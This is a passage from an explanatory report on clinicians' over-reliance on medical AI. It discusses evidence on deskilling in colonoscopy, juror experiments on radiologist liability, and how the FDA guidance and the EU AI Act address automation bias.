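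The confidence figures probably don't show whether physicians could tell which of their diagnoses were wrong. They probably compare each physician's average confidence with their average accuracy, because a gap of 0.040 calculated case by case would mean that physicians were almost certain of every right diagnosis and had almost no confidence in any wrong one. With averages, a physician who was 70% confident in every case and right in seven out of ten would have a gap of zero without knowing which three were wrong.

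The trial also can't show that responsibility itself caused the benefit. Liu and Wu didn't measure how responsible physicians felt, and a neutral message such as "You and the AI disagree. Please check the evidence again" might have worked as well. With only 24 physicians per group, the true benefit could be much smaller than 12.5 points.

Such a reminder would add very little work, since it appears only when the physician and the AI disagree. Liu and Wu caution that its effect could fade as clinicians get used to it. It also works only if the physician answers before seeing the AI's diagnosis. A physician who sees a wrong diagnosis first and adopts it never disagrees with the AI, so the reminder never appears.

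## How do long use, liability and regulation affect reliance?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, and clinicians faced no consequences for disagreeing with the AI. In a hospital, clinicians may use the same tool every day for years. A patient may sue them for dismissing a finding that the AI flagged, and regulators influence what the tool shows.

### Working without the AI after months of use

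In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed when it was switched off. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, and the AI marks possible growths on the screen. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

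Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021, after which it was active only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

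Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to depend on the AI and grew less focused without it. But their before-and-after design can't separate the effect of the AI from that of anything else that changed in the same months. All four centres introduced the AI within three weeks of each other, and the study had no comparison centres without AI.

Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, a large change unrelated to AI, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel. The patients from the waiting lists may also have had fewer adenomas. The fall in adenoma detection remained after the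 researchers adjusted for age and sex, but for more than a third of patients they didn't know the reason for the examination.

Chance could also explain part of the fall. The two centres with the highest detection rates before the AI arrived had the largest falls, as would happen if their rates in those three months had been high by chance. The rate also fell more for the five female doctors (from 37.5% to 22.4%) than for the 14 male doctors (from 25.2% to 22.4%). With so few women, this difference probably reflects those individuals or the centres where they worked.

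The examinations done with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the earlier 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points, so the rate with AI should have been around 36% if the doctors and patients had stayed the same. Either the doctors had become less careful even with the AI on, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Fewer adenomas would lower the detection rates both with and without AI, even if the doctors had lost no skill.

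The researchers also argue that such experienced doctors' skills would be unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this to dismiss the idea that detection would have fallen without the AI, but the same argument makes it harder to believe that the AI eroded the doctors' skills. A lapse in attention is more plausible over three months, and might be easier to reverse. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas per examination before (0.062) and after (0.063), so the additional missed growths may have been mostly the less dangerous ones.

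No follow-up has settled the question. Sánchez, who last searched the literature in August 2026, still relies on this one study for evidence of lost skill and concludes that the size and duration of any effect are unknown. A stronger study would introduce AI at different centres in random order, months apart, so that researchers could compare doctors with and without AI exposure over the same period.

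If the effect is real, a trial whose unaided group consists of regular AI users could also exaggerate the benefit of AI. In the Polish study, AI seems to raise detection by about three points, from 22.4% to 25.3%, when compared with unaided examinations in the same months. But detection with AI was about three points lower than the doctors had achieved before they had it. Clinicians who had lost skill would also be worse at recognising wrong advice.

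### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees

Clinicians who doubt the AI also have to consider the consequences of being wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed, and about a second case involving an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied what the jurors learned about AI.

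| Information about AI in the brain-bleed case | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | Over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), a November news report on the same line of research, gives the 72.9% figure and a similar one, 78.7%, for a missed lung cancer that the AI had flagged. The six-point difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but the increase when the AI found the bleed is too large to be explained that way.

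The jurors' reaction is partly sensible, because a correct flag shows that the bleed was detectable. But they saw only one case, in which the AI was right. If nine out of ten of the AI's flags are false alarms, a radiologist has good reason to doubt any one of them. Jurors were less likely to blame the radiologist when they had information about the AI's error rates.

Liability can make a radiologist follow a flag even when the doubt is sound. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a probability p that a flagged finding is real. An extra scan has a cost C to the patient, in money, radiation and worry, and missing a real finding has a much larger cost B. The scan is in the patient's interest when

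p > C / B

A radiologist who also fears a lawsuit adds an expected legal cost L to each miss, and so orders the scan when

p > C / (B + L)

If B is 20 times C, the scan is worthwhile for the patient above a probability of 5%. If L is also 20 times C, the radiologist orders it above 2.5%. A correct AI flag raises the chance that jurors side with the patient from about 56% to 73%, which would raise L to about 26 times C and lower the threshold to 2.2%. (All figures invented except the jurors' percentages.)

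In this example, most of the pressure to order a scan comes from ordinary fear of lawsuits, and the jurors' harsher view of disagreement adds little. The AI could add more pressure by leaving a record of its flag that a patient's lawyer can find. If this doubled the number of misses that led to a claim, the threshold would fall to about 1.4%. A radiologist who thought a flag had a 2% chance of being right would then order the scan, although 98 of 100 such patients would have nothing wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the juror research, told Bettelheim he was concerned about this kind of defensive medicine. Lawsuits can reveal only the rare cases in which the radiologist was wrong to doubt the flag.

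Bernstein and his colleagues later tested whether the way a radiologist works with the AI changes the verdict. In their 2026 experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people judged the same brain-bleed case, again with an AI that had flagged the bleed. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result available, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

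The 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when there was no AI. The second reading may therefore remove most of the legal penalty for disagreeing with the AI, although the two experiments asked different people slightly different questions. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the researchers' view that a double reading takes longer but should reduce anchoring, and that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. Deference is an odd explanation here, because the radiologist had rejected the AI's finding. Jurors may instead have given credit for the extra effort. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

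### When the AI recommends a treatment

A doctor who receives treatment advice from an AI can be blamed for departing from that advice or from standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how 2,000 American adults weighed these two departures. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for the court-appointed medical experts who strongly influence the outcome of German cases.

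Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed by her chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

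| Participants and dose given | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| US public, standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US public, nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians, standard dose | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians, nonstandard dose | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public, standard dose | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German public, nonstandard dose | 4.80 | 4.73 |

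For the same dose, the doctor was always rated higher when the AI agreed. Among the American public, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points, and keeping to the standard dose raised it by 0.29. A doctor who rejected standard advice got neither increase. A doctor who received nonstandard advice got only one of them whether they accepted or rejected it, so both choices earned similar ratings.

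Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability need not discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. But by the same results, doctors have the strongest legal reason to defer when the AI recommends the usual treatment. Deferring is often the right choice then, but a doctor who knows why the usual dose would be dangerous for a particular patient has to go against both the AI and standard practice. The differences between groups were modest, and the average rating in every group was above the middle of the scale. Participants rated a written case on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence.

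Liability can also discourage hospitals from using AI at all. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) describes a radiologist who would have found a cancer without AI but misses it because the AI did not mark it. A review might conclude that she had deferred to the AI, and a lawsuit could follow. Successes get less attention because hospitals rarely investigate whether the AI deserves credit for a correct diagnosis.

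In Lehner and Yeo's numerical example, AI raises the share of cancers found from 72.5% to 80% and the share of healthy patients correctly cleared from 77.5% to 80%. They assume that a miss caused by the AI carries a penalty of 30 points and that reviewers notice 80% of these misses. A cancer found thanks to the AI earns a bonus of 5 points, but people notice only 1% of these. The hospital's expected score is 0.18 without AI. With AI, it would be 0.40 if only the diagnoses counted, but the penalties and bonuses lower it to 0.15, so the hospital would be better off without the tool even though it helps patients.

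Lehner and Yeo chose all these numbers for illustration, and the jurors were less harsh than the example assumes. When the AI and the radiologist both missed the brain bleed, jurors were no more likely to side with the patient than when there was no AI. But they were not told that the radiologist would have found the bleed without the AI. If a lawyer could show that, a radiologist who deferred to the AI might face as much legal risk as one who disagreed with it.

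### Who should pay for a mistake

Software companies can leave doctors legally responsible by stating in a contract that doctors make the final decision. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, cites an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

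The American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, adopted a policy in November 2026 that would change this. It wants vendors to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. It wants laws to protect physicians when an AI product harms a patient despite being used as intended. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the policy also calls for protection for physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation.

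These two protections would affect reliance in opposite ways. Protecting physicians who decline advice would reduce the pressure to follow a doubtful flag. Protecting them when a faulty product causes harm could weaken their incentive to check its advice, although they often can't check it. The association gives the example of a plausible recommendation, based on incomplete laboratory results, that the physician has no way to verify. In the responsibility experiment in the previous section, telling physicians that developers shared the blame may have lowered their accuracy, but that result could have been due to chance.

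### The US rule on independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support as a medical device and leaves the rest alone. Its current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January. The guidance isn't binding, but it explains how the agency interprets a 2016 law that exempts software from regulation as a device if it meets four criteria. As set out in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the guidance, the software must:

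1. not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors;
2. display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline;
3. support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement;
4. let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The first criterion keeps AI for mammograms, X-rays and colonoscopies under FDA oversight. The ECG machine that printed the wrong diagnosis for the woman with palpitations also stays under oversight, because it analyses the trace of her heartbeat. Software that reads a doctor's written report of the ECG could be exempt.

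The fourth criterion deals most directly with over-reliance. According to CITI Program, the FDA recommends that developers disclose enough to make independent review possible, including the inputs, the data used to develop the software, the results of clinical validation and known limitations. Software for time-critical decisions generally fails this criterion, because clinicians have no time to review the basis for its advice. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* explains that the FDA sees a greater risk of automation bias when clinicians are short of time. The agency previously dealt with urgency under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

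Treating urgent advice as riskier makes sense, but the evidence for this is more limited than the rule implies. Pathologists relied slightly more on AI under a ten-second limit but didn't switch to a wrong answer at the clinical threshold any more often.

The larger problem is that over-reliance depends on what clinicians do, but the fourth criterion concerns what they can review. A developer can meet it by displaying reasons and validation results that nobody reads. Written reasons can even make wrong advice more persuasive, as they did for the medical students choosing drugs. The criterion doesn't require developers to test whether clinicians reject wrong advice. Software that meets all four criteria is exempt from device regulation, so the FDA wouldn't ordinarily review such a test.

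### Human oversight in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of possible automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard or override that output.

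These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws already cover. For high-risk uses that the AI Act lists separately, the duties apply from 2 December 2027.

Knowing about over-reliance is, by itself, a weak safeguard for clinicians. Flawed advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. An override button could also fail to help if doctors rarely used it when the AI was wrong.

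### Would either rule detect over-reliance?

Article 14 and the FDA's fourth criterion both apply to software design, and neither limits how often clinicians may follow wrong advice. To detect over-reliance, a regulator would need the same information as an experimenter: the clinician's own answer, the AI's answer, the final decision and the correct answer.

A hospital cannot tell from override records alone whether clinicians are catching the AI's errors. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and clinicians override 50. They may have caught every error, but if they overrode recommendations at random, they would have caught only two or three and rejected 47 or 48 correct recommendations. To find out which happened, the hospital would have to establish the correct answer for at least a sample of cases, including some in which the clinician agreed with the AI.

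A developer could do part of this before selling a product, by testing clinicians on some cases where the AI's advice is right and others where it is wrong, and publishing their accuracy on each type. Monitoring after sale is more contentious. Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework, and that hospitals want developers to monitor performance. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

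### How the rules would treat a what-if display

Under the US guidance, whether a what-if or trajectory display counts as a device would depend largely on the data it uses and how far ahead it predicts. The FDA counts repeated sensor readings, such as those from a continuous glucose monitor, as a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. Occasional measurements, such as a routine blood pressure reading, generally don't count as a pattern. A display like CoMET, which draws on continuous monitoring, would therefore be a device, while one that used a few blood results might not be.

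The guidance also distinguishes between near and distant forecasts. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still oversee the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

The hypothetical display that forecast the woman's five-year risk of stroke resembles the first of these products. If it used only her recorded diagnoses and routine measurements, it could well escape oversight, even though it wrongly showed that a blood thinner would raise her risk. The four criteria don't distinguish software that recalculates a forecast from software that estimates what a treatment would do. The doctor could review every input and still not see the confounding that caused the error.

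Article 14 addresses the problem more directly, because it requires that people can interpret the output correctly. Some of the German heart professionals mistook what-if scenarios for successive measurements or for a guide to treatment. A developer who tested users' understanding would find both mistakes. But a doctor who interprets a treatment simulation as its developer intended can still be misled if the estimate is confounded. To prevent that, a regulator would have to ask for evidence that the predicted treatment effects are right, such as a comparison with a randomised trial.
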